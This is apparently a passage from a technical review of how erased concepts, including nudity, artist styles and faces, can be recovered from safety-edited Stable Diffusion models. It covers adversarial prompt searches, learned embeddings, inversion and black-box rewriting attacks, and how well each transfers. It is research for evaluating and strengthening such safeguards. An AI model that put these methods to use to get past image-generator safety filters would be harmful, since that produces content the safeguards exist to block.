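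This doesn't mean that UCE is inherently resistant, because the erasure method is a poor guide to how a particular copy will respond. Zhang and colleagues left UCE out of their nudity tests because they couldn't reproduce its erasure of nudity. Kolton and colleagues list a 79.58% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk on another copy, which let through 21.83% of ordinary prompts. Han and colleagues got only 1.4% when they ran the attack directly on their own copy. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), adversarial prompts raised the rate at which concepts reappeared by 18.4 points on UCE and 40.2 on ESD. But when Jain and colleagues reran P4D's universal prompts, UCE was easier to get past than either ESD or CA.

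The choice of concept explains less of the difference between 2023 and 2024 than it seems to. The prompts that failed on UCE and CA in 2024 were for nudity, as were those with high rates in 2023. Concept may still play a part, since a prompt can suggest nudity in many ways without naming it, while there are far fewer ways to suggest a face or a painter's style. When the concept, search and erasure method were the same, the results were similar in both years. Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts gained 23 points on ESD in 2023 and 21.5 in 2024.

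The remaining difference is between text and embeddings. In Han and colleagues' experiments, embeddings recovered styles and faces that text could not, which they attribute to the limited vocabulary available to a prompt. Other experiments suggest that the search matters at least as much. In *Prompting4Debugging*, a search that could use any vectors recovered nudity from ESD for 13.32% of starting prompts, while P4D's search for 16 real tokens succeeded for 50.65%. For French horns, the figures were 25.02% and 62.62%. Beerens and colleagues' own search also found strings of real tokens that restored Van Gogh's style in 64.0% of images from ESD. That search had access to the model it attacked, so the result shows that suitable text exists but not that it would transfer. There is even less evidence for faces, because none of these text searches reliably recovered one from its source model,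 leaving no prompt to test on another.

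## What the different erasure methods leave intact

A prompt that recovers a concept from ESD, UCE and SLD alike must rely on something all three leave intact. This may be the text encoder, which still gives many different wordings a similar meaning. Or each method may erase the concept only for inputs close to its name, so that more distant inputs still produce it. The denoiser may also still be able to draw the concept whenever an input specifies it.

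These explanations can all be true at once, because a recovery prompt has to express the concept through the encoder, avoid the edit, and reach a denoiser that can act on the concept. But the explanations lead to different predictions about which prompts will transfer, and some experiments provide evidence about those predictions.

### The unchanged text encoder

ESD, CA, FMN, UCE, SLD and negative prompts all keep the base model's text encoder, so a given string of tokens produces the same vectors in every version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 erased with these methods. If the shared encoder explains why recovery prompts transfer, prompts found with the encoder alone should work widely, and prompts should stop working on models with a different encoder.

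The evidence that recovery prompts transfer widely across erasure methods is mixed. Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, which were found without using an image generator, beat ordinary prompts on ESD, SLD and negative prompting. But they produced no nudity on Han and colleagues' copy of UCE, even though it had the same encoder as the models where the prompts worked. The shared encoder may be necessary for transfer, but it can't explain why a prompt works on one model and fails on another.

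The prediction about different encoders is less accurate. P4D's 16-token prompts from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has its own encoder, worked on ESD more than twice as often as those from SLD, which has the same encoder as ESD. Both encoders learned from captioned images, so perhaps the prompts from version 2.0 contained words that both associate with nudity.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, give the clearest picture of what the alternative routes look like. They learn a recovery embedding on an erased model, but require it to be a weighted sum of the encoder's existing token vectors $v_i$:

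$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0 .$$

The largest weights then show which ordinary words make up the embedding. When the erased concept is "church", these are biblical names and words for activities that take place in churches. Chen and colleagues then remove this embedding's direction from every token vector and learn another embedding from what remains. They can repeat this to find several orthogonal embeddings that each recover the concept. They report that their embeddings transfer between erased models better than those found by earlier searches.

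The restriction to weighted sums is weaker than it looks because the vocabulary has far more tokens than each vector has dimensions, so the sums can produce many vectors, including meaningless ones. The better evidence is that the most heavily weighted words are related to the concept. Chen and colleagues caution that the concept may not be entirely linear and that another search could find a different set of directions.

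An erasure inside the text encoder could close many of these routes, but it would leave the denoiser as it was.

### Edits that cover only the name

A small example shows how an edit can succeed completely and still leave a route open. Suppose that text vectors have three numbers, and that a projection matrix turns them into two outputs, the first of which stands for the concept:

$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

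The concept's name is the input $(1,0,0)$, which produces one unit of the concept. The input $(0,1,0)$ is unrelated to the concept. The input $(0,0,1)$ is another phrase, which produces 0.9 units of the concept and 0.1 units of something harmless.

To erase the concept with UCE's formula, we map the name to zero and preserve the other two inputs. The three inputs have length one and are at right angles, so the matrix that the formula inverts is the identity, and the solution is

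$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This solution meets the objective exactly. The name now produces nothing, but the other phrase still produces 0.9 of the concept.

The editor asked for the phrase to be preserved, presumably without knowing what it could do. Leaving it off both lists wouldn't have helped, because the inverse would not exist unless the objective also penalized changes to the matrix, and that penalty would keep the phrase's output unchanged. The editor could remove the concept from the phrase's output and keep the harmless part by mapping $(0,0,1)$ to $(0, 0.1)$, but only after discovering the phrase.

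Most real text vectors overlap with the name to some degree. The edit in the example subtracts only the part of an input that lies along the name:

$$Wx = W_{\text{old}}\,x - x_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the mixed input $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the concept output falls from 1.32 to 0.72. A little over half of it remains, so a recovery input doesn't have to avoid the name entirely.

Training can leave the same gap. ESD-x and CA change the key and value matrices by gradient descent instead of by a formula. For a layer with output $y = Wc$ and a loss $L$, the gradient is

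$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,c^{T}.$$

A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to $c^{T}x$, the overlap between $x$ and the training input. If we train the example matrix only on the name, its third column never changes, and $(0,0,1)$ still gives 0.9. Real training prompts contain several tokens, so training on them affects more inputs, but it still doesn't directly target a phrase that doesn't appear in them.

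That argument applies only to layers that take text as input. ESD-u changes the other layers, which process every image regardless of the prompt. It can therefore change the images generated from phrases very different from the erased name, although its loss, like that of ESD-x, measures erasure only on the name.

Guidance still lets some inputs produce the concept, but for a different reason, which is that it compares the denoiser's predictions rather than the text vectors. The outputs of the old matrix can stand in for those predictions, with zero for an empty prompt. With the name as the negative prompt and $\alpha = 7.5$, the concept output for the phrase $(0,0,1)$ is 0.25, compared with 6.75 under ordinary guidance. Negative prompting therefore blocks this phrase fairly well, even though UCE missed it, but a phrase 20% stronger gives 1.6. The same kind of input can get past both types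 of erasure, but it has to differ from the name to get past a weight edit and express the concept strongly enough to get past guidance.

This could be one reason prompts transfer unevenly. An input that is far from the name but weak should work on UCE and fail on negative prompting, and a strong input close to the name should do the reverse. None of the transfer tests measured both properties, so the idea remains untested.

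### Embeddings that work before and after erasure

If erasure blocks only some of the routes to a concept, the remaining routes should also work on the base model, because they existed before the edit. In the example, $(0,0,1)$ gives 0.9 with either matrix. A search could also find an input that exploits an accident of the edited weights, and there would be no reason to expect that input to work on the base model.

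*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports Van Gogh embeddings that also worked on the unerased model, as would be expected if erasure made only narrow edits. Pham, Marshall and colleagues had suspected that erasure methods amount to "input filtering", in which the model stops responding to the concept's name and related prompts but keeps the concept. They conclude that erasure moves the concept to new embeddings and does not remove it.

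The result covers one style and consists of example pictures, with no success rate. It also can't show whether two methods leave the same ways to recover an erased concept. That depends on what else each edit happened to block, which would fit the separate clusters of embeddings that Han and colleagues plotted.

In a workshop paper from late 2025, *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues reused one embedding on several erased models. They worked with DUO, a method that fine-tunes a generator on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They found that adding guidance such as SLD to models already erased with DUO often brought little benefit. The erased models no longer responded properly to the texts that guidance uses to describe unwanted content.

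Shin and colleagues therefore replaced the text with an embedding learned on the erased model. They also took the embedding from one checkpoint and used it on three others, which DUO had erased with different strengths. The table gives the share of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts that failed to produce nudity when they combined DUO with SLD-Medium:

| DUO checkpoint | DUO alone | SLD with ordinary text | SLD with the checkpoint's own embedding | SLD with the shared embedding |
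|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest erasure setting | 89.74% | 94.74% | 100% | 100% |
| Second weakest setting | 71.58% | 71.58% | 98.95% | 98.95% |
| Weakest setting | 44.21% | 48.42% | 93.68% | 90.53% |

The shared embedding defended these checkpoints almost as well as one learned on the checkpoint itself. Shin and colleagues used it as a prompt only on the unerased base model, and they show one harmful picture that it produced there. They don't report whether it would make another erased checkpoint draw nudity.

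Guidance with the shared embedding can steer away from nudity only if the checkpoint's denoiser responds to that embedding in a way related to nudity. Ordinary text was much less effective at blocking nudity, which suggests that the name had lost its effect and another input had kept it. Part of the improvement could also come from the shared embedding disturbing the picture more. On the weakest checkpoint, similarity to the base model's pictures fell from 0.78 with ordinary text to 0.69 with the shared embedding, although blocking nudity would itself lower that score.

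All the checkpoints were made with DUO from the same base model. The experiment therefore shows that an embedding can transfer between different strengths of DUO, but it did not test whether the embedding would work on ESD or UCE.

### A denoiser that can still draw the concept

SLD and negative prompts leave the denoiser unchanged, and UCE, ESD-x and the usual version of CA change only its cross-attention. ESD-u and FMN can change weights outside the cross-attention, but they start from a network that can already draw the concept and fine-tune it only briefly. If all these models can still draw the concept, any input that bypasses the erasure should bring it back.

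It also follows that recovery should be complete where the weights haven't changed. We can check this against Pham and colleagues' results for ten kinds of object. They learned each embedding on the model under attack, so the results measure recovery, not transfer. Each cell below gives the average recognition rate with ordinary prompts, then with learned embeddings. SLD was run at its Medium setting. Selective Amnesia is another fine-tuning method, which trains the model to draw a substitute.

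| Model | Ten objects | Two celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unerased, ordinary prompts | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| SLD | 23.0% → 79.5% | 5.0% → 72.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% → 76.2% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| ESD | 0.2% → 60.1% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 62.3% |
| CA | 0.04% → 45.5% | 1.9% → 76.6% |
| FMN | 3.9% → 44.6% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% → 40.3% | 4.8% → 67.1% |

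For objects, the two methods that don't change the weights returned to the base model's level and the other five fell short of it, as one would expect if changing the weights does some real damage to the concept. The pattern doesn't hold for celebrities, where CA, which does change the weights, had the highest rate. Recovery also varied widely between objects. With FMN, learned embeddings recovered six of the objects at least 59% of the time but almost never recovered chain saws, churches or English springers.

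*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two models of how erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the network retains the information needed to generate the concept, but a prompt no longer guides generation toward it. In "destruction-based removal", the prompt still guides generation toward the concept, but the network has become unlikely to produce it and generates something similar instead. Avoidance includes ESD and UCE, which change the network's weights, as well as methods that act only during generation.

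The tests covered ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, and used several probes. Some probes searched for an embedding or a prompt that would bring back the erased concept. In another, the unerased model carried out the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. A noise probe added extra random noise after each step to try to make the concept reappear. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. Its last row covers other concepts, as a check for general damage to the model.

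| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Learned embedding | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 3.7% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Finishing after 5 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
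| Finishing after 10 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Other concepts, ordinary prompts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.8% | 60.4% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at drawing it and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains against recovery inputs. Models erased by these three methods resisted most of the probes but also drew other concepts less well. General damage can't fully explain their resistance, because the model erased by gradient ascent still drew other concepts correctly about half the time and almost never drew the erased one.

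Lu and colleagues place UCE and both versions of ESD nearer to avoidance, and gradient ascent nearer to removal. The other methods are harder to classify. After the unerased model had run ten steps, STEREO completed the concept 21.2% of the time, and the task-vector model could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing. Classifier scores on this fill-in task were between 62% and 69% for every method, but they are weak evidence because the classifier was also given the visible part of the picture.

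The noise probe is particularly useful because it adds no information about the concept. The prompt still names the concept, so the recovered pictures can't come from a phrase that the edit didn't cover. The model must still partly link the name to the concept. The results call for some caution because Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the concept. A standard sampler with ordinary amounts of noise also reached 20.38% on ESD-x, 16.85% on UCE and 13.00% on ESD-u, so for UCE the extra noise added only five points.

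### Recovery without any text

A more direct way to test the denoiser is to remove the prompt. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) does this through inversion, which runs the generation process backwards from a picture of the erased concept to noise that should lead to it. Inversion relies on a deterministic sampler, which always produces the same picture from the same starting noise. The usual inversion formula makes a small error at each step, and without a prompt these errors add up, so TINA corrects each step before taking the next. The erased model then generates a picture from the resulting noise, with an empty prompt.

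TINA recovered nudity from eight erased models at rates between 71% and 98%. It also recovered the tench, a fish, in 72% of attempts on STEREO, compared with at most 2% for the three searches through text or embeddings. Xiang and colleagues concluded that erasure methods only hide concepts by cutting the links between text and images.

Five months later, the same team found a serious problem with this conclusion. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the original method on an untrained denoiser with random weights. The method still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. The denoiser had learned neither, so the picture came from the starting noise.

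TINA+ tries to exclude such cases by checking how large the noisy picture $z_t$ is at each step. If $z_0$ is the compressed picture, $D$ is the number of values in it, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal's energy left at step $t$, then adding noise in the normal way gives an expected squared size of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D .$$

In the random network, the size collapsed far below this value. TINA+ penalizes such a collapse, and also begins the inversion from a partly noised picture because the earliest steps are unstable. The results for Van Gogh's style show how much the control matters:

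| Model | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | 0% |
| ESD | 70% | 60% |
| FMN | 72% | 70% |
| CA | 74% | 72% |
| STEREO | 44% | 46% |

On these figures, the original TINA provided almost no evidence about Van Gogh. It did only 10 to 14 points better on ESD, FMN and CA than on a control network with no learned knowledge, and it did worse on STEREO. TINA+ passed the control, and its success rates for nudity ranged from 74% to 100%.

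Even so, the random network is an easy control to pass. The team designed the penalty around that failure, and a working generator differs from random weights in many ways besides having learned to depict Taylor Swift. With inversion, which people use to edit real photographs, a good generator can often redraw a picture of something it never learned by name. A better control would be a generator trained normally on everything except the concept. If TINA+ failed on that generator but succeeded on an erased model, that would be good evidence that the erased model had kept the concept.

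*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that erased models can rebuild pictures of an erased concept from suitable starting noise, and that many different starting points lead to the same picture. This may mean that the concept survives throughout the network, or that the search can make the network redraw any target picture.

### Does the input supply the concept?

This problem also applies to learned embeddings, though probably less severely. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the starting noise has 16,384 values, as many as the compressed picture, so it can encode the whole picture. The embedding for a single word has 768 values, and sixteen text tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 carry at most about 250 bits. The less information an input can hold, the more of the picture must come from the model. Of the three, recovery by ordinary text is therefore the strongest evidence that the model's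 knowledge survived, followed by recovery by an embedding and then by starting noise.

But even a short text can describe something new by combining concepts the model has already learned. Pham and colleagues therefore tested whether textual inversion could produce concepts missing from the training data. In a large web collection of the kind used for such training, they found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Inversion worked much worse for the last two. In a more controlled experiment, they trained two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of the training data for one. Inversion also worked worse for zeros on that generator.

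These controls make it unlikely that embeddings supply the whole concept. They don't show how much an embedding can supply, because the results are example pictures without success rates, and a "worse" result isn't necessarily a failure. An embedding that contained everything necessary should transfer to almost any model, but many of Han and colleagues' embeddings worked on one erased model and failed on another.

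Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, deliberately supplied information inside the denoiser. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and found features that responded to the concept in the original model but less so after erasure. They then took the original model's response and added it to the erased model's activity as it generated an image.

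The same addition also worked on scenes not used to construct it. Averaged over cats, bicycles, trucks and fire hydrants, it restored the object in 85% of pictures from ESD-x, 83% from UCE and 52% from ESD-u. Random features with the same values almost never restored the object on these models. The restoration rates are somewhat inflated, because the results table uses whichever of two ways of choosing the layers worked better for each case.

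The gap between ESD-x and ESD-u fits with an intact denoiser, since ESD-u changes the layers that produce most of the image and ESD-x leaves them unchanged. It also suggests that the added information wasn't sufficient by itself. Van Gogh's style returned in only 12% of pictures from ESD-x and 15% from UCE, and Monet's never returned. Seurat's returned in 94% and 78%, so the obstacle wasn't style in general. Shi and colleagues accept that some of the recovered content may come from the information they supplied, and some pictures showed only the texture or parts of an object.

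### The common base model

Nearly all the erased models in the transfer tests began as Stable Diffusion v1.4. If erasure changes the weights only slightly, two erased copies will respond to most inputs almost identically, and recovery prompts may transfer between them for the same reason that ordinary prompts do. Their shared failure would then come mostly from their common origin rather than from similarities between the erasure methods.

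*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that an erased model can often relearn the concept with relatively little effort, which gives some support to the idea that erased models stay close to their origin. But a common origin can't account for all transfer, since P4D's prompts from Stable Diffusion 2.0 did better on ESD than those from SLD, which shares ESD's original weights.

Experiments on other kinds of generator show that the weakness isn't unique to Stable Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. In 50 attempts, ordinary prompts then never produced a parachute, while TINA+ produced one 42 times. But they fitted the starting noise to the erased PixArt model, so the experiment didn't test whether inputs would transfer to or from Stable Diffusion.

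Researchers could separate the effect of the weights from that of the text encoder by training two generators independently with the same encoder and the same pictures. They could then erase one concept from several copies of each generator, using different methods, and test whether recovery prompts found for one copy work on the others. If prompts transferred well only between copies of the same generator, the shared weights would be the likely cause. If they transferred equally well to copies of the other generator, the more likely cause would be the encoder, or associations that any generator would learn from the same pictures.

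## Searches that succeed against many erasure methods

Since 2025, several teams have reported searches that recover a concept from almost every erased model they tried. A search may find one prompt that works on many models, or a different prompt for each. Either result shows that the erasure methods are vulnerable, but a prompt has transferred only if it works unchanged on another model.

High success rates on two models are a poor guide to whether prompts transfer between them, because a search can find a working prompt for each model even if no prompt works on both. For example, Han and colleagues' searches recovered Obama's face from both UCE and ESD, but the embeddings found on UCE never worked on ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk has also succeeded against many erasure methods when run separately on each, but its prompts transfer poorly between base models, according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026).

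Some newer searches train a language model to write the prompts, so the strategy it learns could also transfer to other erased models. Success on a second erased model counts as prompt transfer only if the language model gets no feedback from that second model.

### Prompts and random seeds

A generator starts from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. Beerens and colleagues argue that earlier searches fitted their prompts to one seed. Such prompts would probably transfer badly to another model, because changing the model alters the course of generation, as changing the seed does.

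P4D's seed check seems to contradict this, because its successful prompts worked with about 7 to 10 out of 10 new seeds, depending on the model. But the check left out failed searches. On ESD, 50.65% of the searches for 16-token prompts succeeded, and those prompts produced nudity with 74% of new seeds. If the prompts from failed searches produced none, P4D's success rate per image would be about 38%. Beerens and colleagues, who counted every image from every prompt, measured 37.6%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different detectors and prompt lengths. Still, it suggests that the results are compatible, and that about half of P4D's searches found a prompt that worked with most seeds while the rest found little.

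Ordinary prompts depend on the seed too, which affects what counts as a blocked prompt. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran 200 nudity prompts on nine erased models, once with each prompt's original seed and then with 20 others. They also measured how often nudity appeared with the new seeds when a prompt had passed as safe with its original one. Here are the results for seven of the nine, which include MACE and Receler, two methods that add small trained components to cross-attention, and SalUn, which retrains only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the concept:

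| Model | Images with nudity, all prompts | Images with nudity, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 85% | 70% |
| FMN | 81% | 55% |
| UCE | 33% | 25% |
| MACE | 31% | 22% |
| Receler | 17% | 12% |
| ESD | 13% | 7% |
| ACE | 12% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2% | 1% |

The two columns would be equal if the seed alone decided the outcome, and the last column would be zero if the prompt alone did. UCE is close to the first case, and ESD is about halfway between the two. When UCE seems to block a prompt, the same prompt still produces nudity in a quarter of new images. So when a search generates dozens of images per prompt and the no-attack rate is based on one image per prompt, some of the apparent gain may come only from the extra tries.

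### What RECORD gained

Beerens and colleagues designed their search, RECORD, to find prompts that work across seeds. Like P4D, it matches the erased model's noise predictions to those of the base model, which is prompted with the concept's name. RECORD starts with random tokens and changes them one at a time, keeping a change only if it improves the match over a fixed set of noisy images, so a prompt can't succeed by suiting just one of them. The search needs the weights of both models.

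For each erased model, the team produced 50 prompts and made ten images from each. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the classifier, asking which of about 50 descriptions best explained each picture. The results for Van Gogh's style include SPM, which adds small removable modules to the denoiser, and AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder:

| Erased model | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | RECORD |
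|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.4% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 64.0% |
| FMN | 17.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 76.8% |
| CA | 32.2% | 17.0% | 49.8% | 94.0% |
| SPM | 45.4% | 34.6% | 54.8% | 95.6% |
| UCE | 52.8% | 42.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |

RECORD's largest relative gain over the earlier searches was for parachutes on AdvUnlearn, where it reached 35.6%, 17.8 times P4D's 2.0%. The multiple was this high largely because P4D scored so low. The gain was about 34 percentage points, compared with 57 for Van Gogh on ESD, where the multiple was only about ten.

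The comparison may also have put the older searches at a disadvantage. UnlearnDiffAtk had to search for a much longer prompt than usual, and on three of the six models it did worse than ordinary prompts. But prompt length doesn't explain RECORD's lead over P4D. With a quarter as many tokens, RECORD still recovered Van Gogh's style in 26.2% of images from ESD and 94.2% from UCE, more than P4D did with full-length prompts.

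The results for nudity were much weaker. RECORD reached 70.6% on ESD, compared with 49.2% for ordinary prompts, but only 39.2% on AdvUnlearn, compared with 38.4%. On SalUn it did slightly worse than P4D. ScissorHands, another fine-tuning method, resisted nearly everything. RECORD recovered churches from it in 8.6% of images and parachutes in 2.0%. Beerens and colleagues attribute this to the general damage ScissorHands does to image quality.

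Every search ran on the model under attack, and no tests of the prompts on other models are reported. The six Van Gogh results could therefore come from six unrelated sets of prompts. Exchanging prompts between ESD and AdvUnlearn would be especially informative because ESD changes only the denoiser and AdvUnlearn only the encoder. If a prompt worked on both, a flaw specific to one edit would not explain its success.

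AdvUnlearn also provides a rare test of whether a failed search shows that a concept is gone. Beerens and colleagues' whole-prompt embeddings bypass the text encoder, and AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged. If the base model can draw a concept, the original encoder's output for the concept's name must therefore still work as an embedding. Yet for parachutes, the learned embeddings succeeded in at most 46.6% of images, compared with 99.4% on ESD. A search can miss inputs that are certain to exist, so its failure is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

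### Different activity, same style

Beerens and colleagues tracked how their searches moved through the space of encoded prompts. An embedding search that started close to the request for a Van Gogh painting moved further from that request on an erased model than on the base model. This fits Han and colleagues' idea that erasure is most thorough around the concept's name. RECORD's token searches took larger jumps and ended far from the name. The pattern was much the same for ESD and AdvUnlearn, although they change different parts of the model.

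The team also measured activity inside the denoiser, at its narrowest layer and the one just before it. They tracked how far this activity departed, as the image formed, from that of the base model generating a Van Gogh-style image from an ordinary prompt. For each erased model, they averaged the results over 20 successful recovery prompts.

When the erased models produced the recovered Van Goghs, their activity was about as far from the reference as the base model's activity when it drew a sports car. Their activity stayed much closer to the reference when they received the ordinary request, although those pictures lacked the style. Beerens and colleagues conclude that erasure leaves the information in the denoiser and changes how it responds to text.

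The conclusion may be right, but this measurement does not strongly support it. If pictures with the style are far from the reference and pictures without it are close, distance is a poor measure of style. It may mostly reflect subject and layout, which a string of odd tokens would change and an ordinary prompt would keep. The comparison does make it unlikely that recovery prompts simply restore the base model's usual way of producing a Van Gogh. But the team compared each erased model only with the base model, so the comparison can't show whether prompts that work on different erased models rely on the same alternative.

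### What transfers in ReLAPSe

In February 2026, Kolton and colleagues introduced ReLAPSe, which trains a language model to rewrite prompts. The reward is based on the erased model's noise-prediction error, which UnlearnDiffAtk also uses. One version trains on a single prompt and stops once it succeeds. The other trains on all the prompts for a concept together and learns a shared policy that can write recovery prompts without a new search. Kolton and colleagues describe what the language model learns as transferable.

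| Erased model | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Shared policy | Trained on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 73.24% | 95.77% | 100% |
| FMN | 88.03% | 97.89% | 90.85% | 100% |
| SPM | 54.93% | 91.55% | 87.32% | 100% |
| UCE | 21.83% | 79.58% | 50.00% | 98.59% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.70% | 21.83% | 84.51% | 93.66% |
| SalUn | 1.41% | 18.31% | 7.04% | 58.45% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 6.34% | 4.93% | 62.68% |
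| EraseDiff | 0% | 2.10% | 0% | 19.01% |

These nudity results, like the tables for Van Gogh's style and for objects, list the erased model under attack but no separate model on which the policy learned. Without source and target pairs, they give no transfer rate for either the prompts or the policy. Since the reward comes from an erased model's own denoiser, the team presumably trained a separate policy for each erased model.

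The shared policy does seem to apply what it learned from one prompt to others within the same concept, but this is uncertain because it trained on the entire dataset and the scores may cover the same prompts. It gained 75 points over ordinary prompts on ESD and 77 on AdvUnlearn, but fewer than six on SalUn and ScissorHands and none on EraseDiff. Training on each prompt separately recovered nudity from all of these models, so the shared policy's failures don't mean that no prompt would work.

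The shared policy also worked well on objects. For parachutes, its prompts succeeded 94% of the time on ESD and 98% on AdvUnlearn, compared with 4% and 14% for ordinary prompts. It was less effective for Van Gogh's style, succeeding 34% of the time on ESD, 36% on FMN and 64% on AdvUnlearn.

The gains look larger because a starting prompt counts as a success if any of several rewrites works, while ordinary prompts get no matching extra tries in the no-attack rate. They also look larger because some of the published rewrites ask for nudity more openly than the original prompt did. Others keep an object's name and add details of the scene. Stronger wording may account for some of the recoveries, as it may for Ring-A-Bell's. Kolton and colleagues don't run the rewrites on the unerased model to find out how much.

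### A search that sees only the images

RECORD and ReLAPSe both need the erased model's weights. BEAP, described in *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), needs only the images that the model returns. A language model rewrites the request in ordinary sentences, then revises them using scores for whether each image shows the concept, how well it matches the original request and how good it looks. The language model also receives a list of words that a text encoder places near the concept.

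The team started from the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity ratings and allowed up to 100 images for each. A detector that had played no part in the search gave these results:

| Erased model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP | BEAP, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 99% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 95% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 97% | 42% |
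| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 99% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 99% | 55% |
| Average | 27.2% | 42.0% | 56.2% | 97.8% | 53.2% |

BEAP averaged 97.8%, well above UnlearnDiffAtk's 56.2%, even though UnlearnDiffAtk had access to the weights. The stricter test also requires the image to match the request and look good. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute UCE's low score on this test to the generally poor quality of that model's images.

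The unerased model produced nudity for only 50% of the original prompts. The models erased with ESD and SPM still produced it for 46%, so these methods had blocked almost nothing, and BEAP succeeded on them mostly by getting more nudity than the original wording did. The results for UCE and MACE are much better evidence of recovery, because both had blocked most of the prompts. Running BEAP on the unerased model would show how much of the increase comes from better wording, but the paper doesn't include that test.

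The comparison also doesn't control for the number of tries. Ordinary prompts had one image each, while BEAP used 32.1 on average, counting failed searches at the full 100. Ordinary rewording without any feedback might have recovered some of the same cases, just as random text did for Zhang and colleagues on ESD. The figure of 32.1 also assumes that the search stops as soon as the separate detector finds nudity. In practice, the search continues until an image also passes on quality and match, and the same calculation for this stricter test gives about 87 images per prompt.

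BEAP found each prompt on the model it was attacking, and Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test the prompts on the other four. Running each of the 1,000 final prompts once on each of the other models would have meant generating 4,000 images, about an eighth of the 32,100 that the searches needed even by the lower count.

The only evidence of transfer in the table comes from Ring-A-Bell, a baseline. Its prompts depend only on the text encoder, so all five models presumably received the same ones. They beat ordinary prompts by 35 points on Receler and 26 on UCE, but did ten points worse on MACE. Their nine-point gain on ESD is within two standard errors of zero. By contrast, Ring-A-Bell had produced no nudity on Han and colleagues' copy of UCE.

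Komaei Koma and colleagues also tried to recover golf balls from two models, one erased with UCE and the other with Receler, using 50 prompts that named golf balls. UCE had hardly erased the concept, since ordinary prompts still produced golf balls 88% of the time. Receler had blocked every ordinary prompt, but BEAP recovered golf balls from that model for 92% of the prompts, and Ring-A-Bell for 8%.

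In a last experiment, the team took BEAP's word list from a different text encoder, the kind used in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Success rates for nudity hardly changed, at 97% to 100% on the four models tested. Without any list, they were 86% on MACE and at least 95% on the other three. So the search doesn't require knowledge of the target's encoder. But the erased models all used the encoder from Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt found on one of them would still work on a generator with another encoder.

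## Erasure methods built to resist recovery prompts

A search for recovery prompts shows a developer which inputs an erasure missed. Several newer methods therefore run a search of their own during erasure and then erase whatever it finds. Others move the erasure into the text encoder or inspect the picture while it forms. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the cost of several such methods, including their own, S-GRACE:

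| Method | Part changed | Recovery inputs used | Time for one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, for comparison | Denoiser | None | 40 minutes |
| Receler | Small modules added to the denoiser | 500 | 90 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 800 | 19.5 hours |
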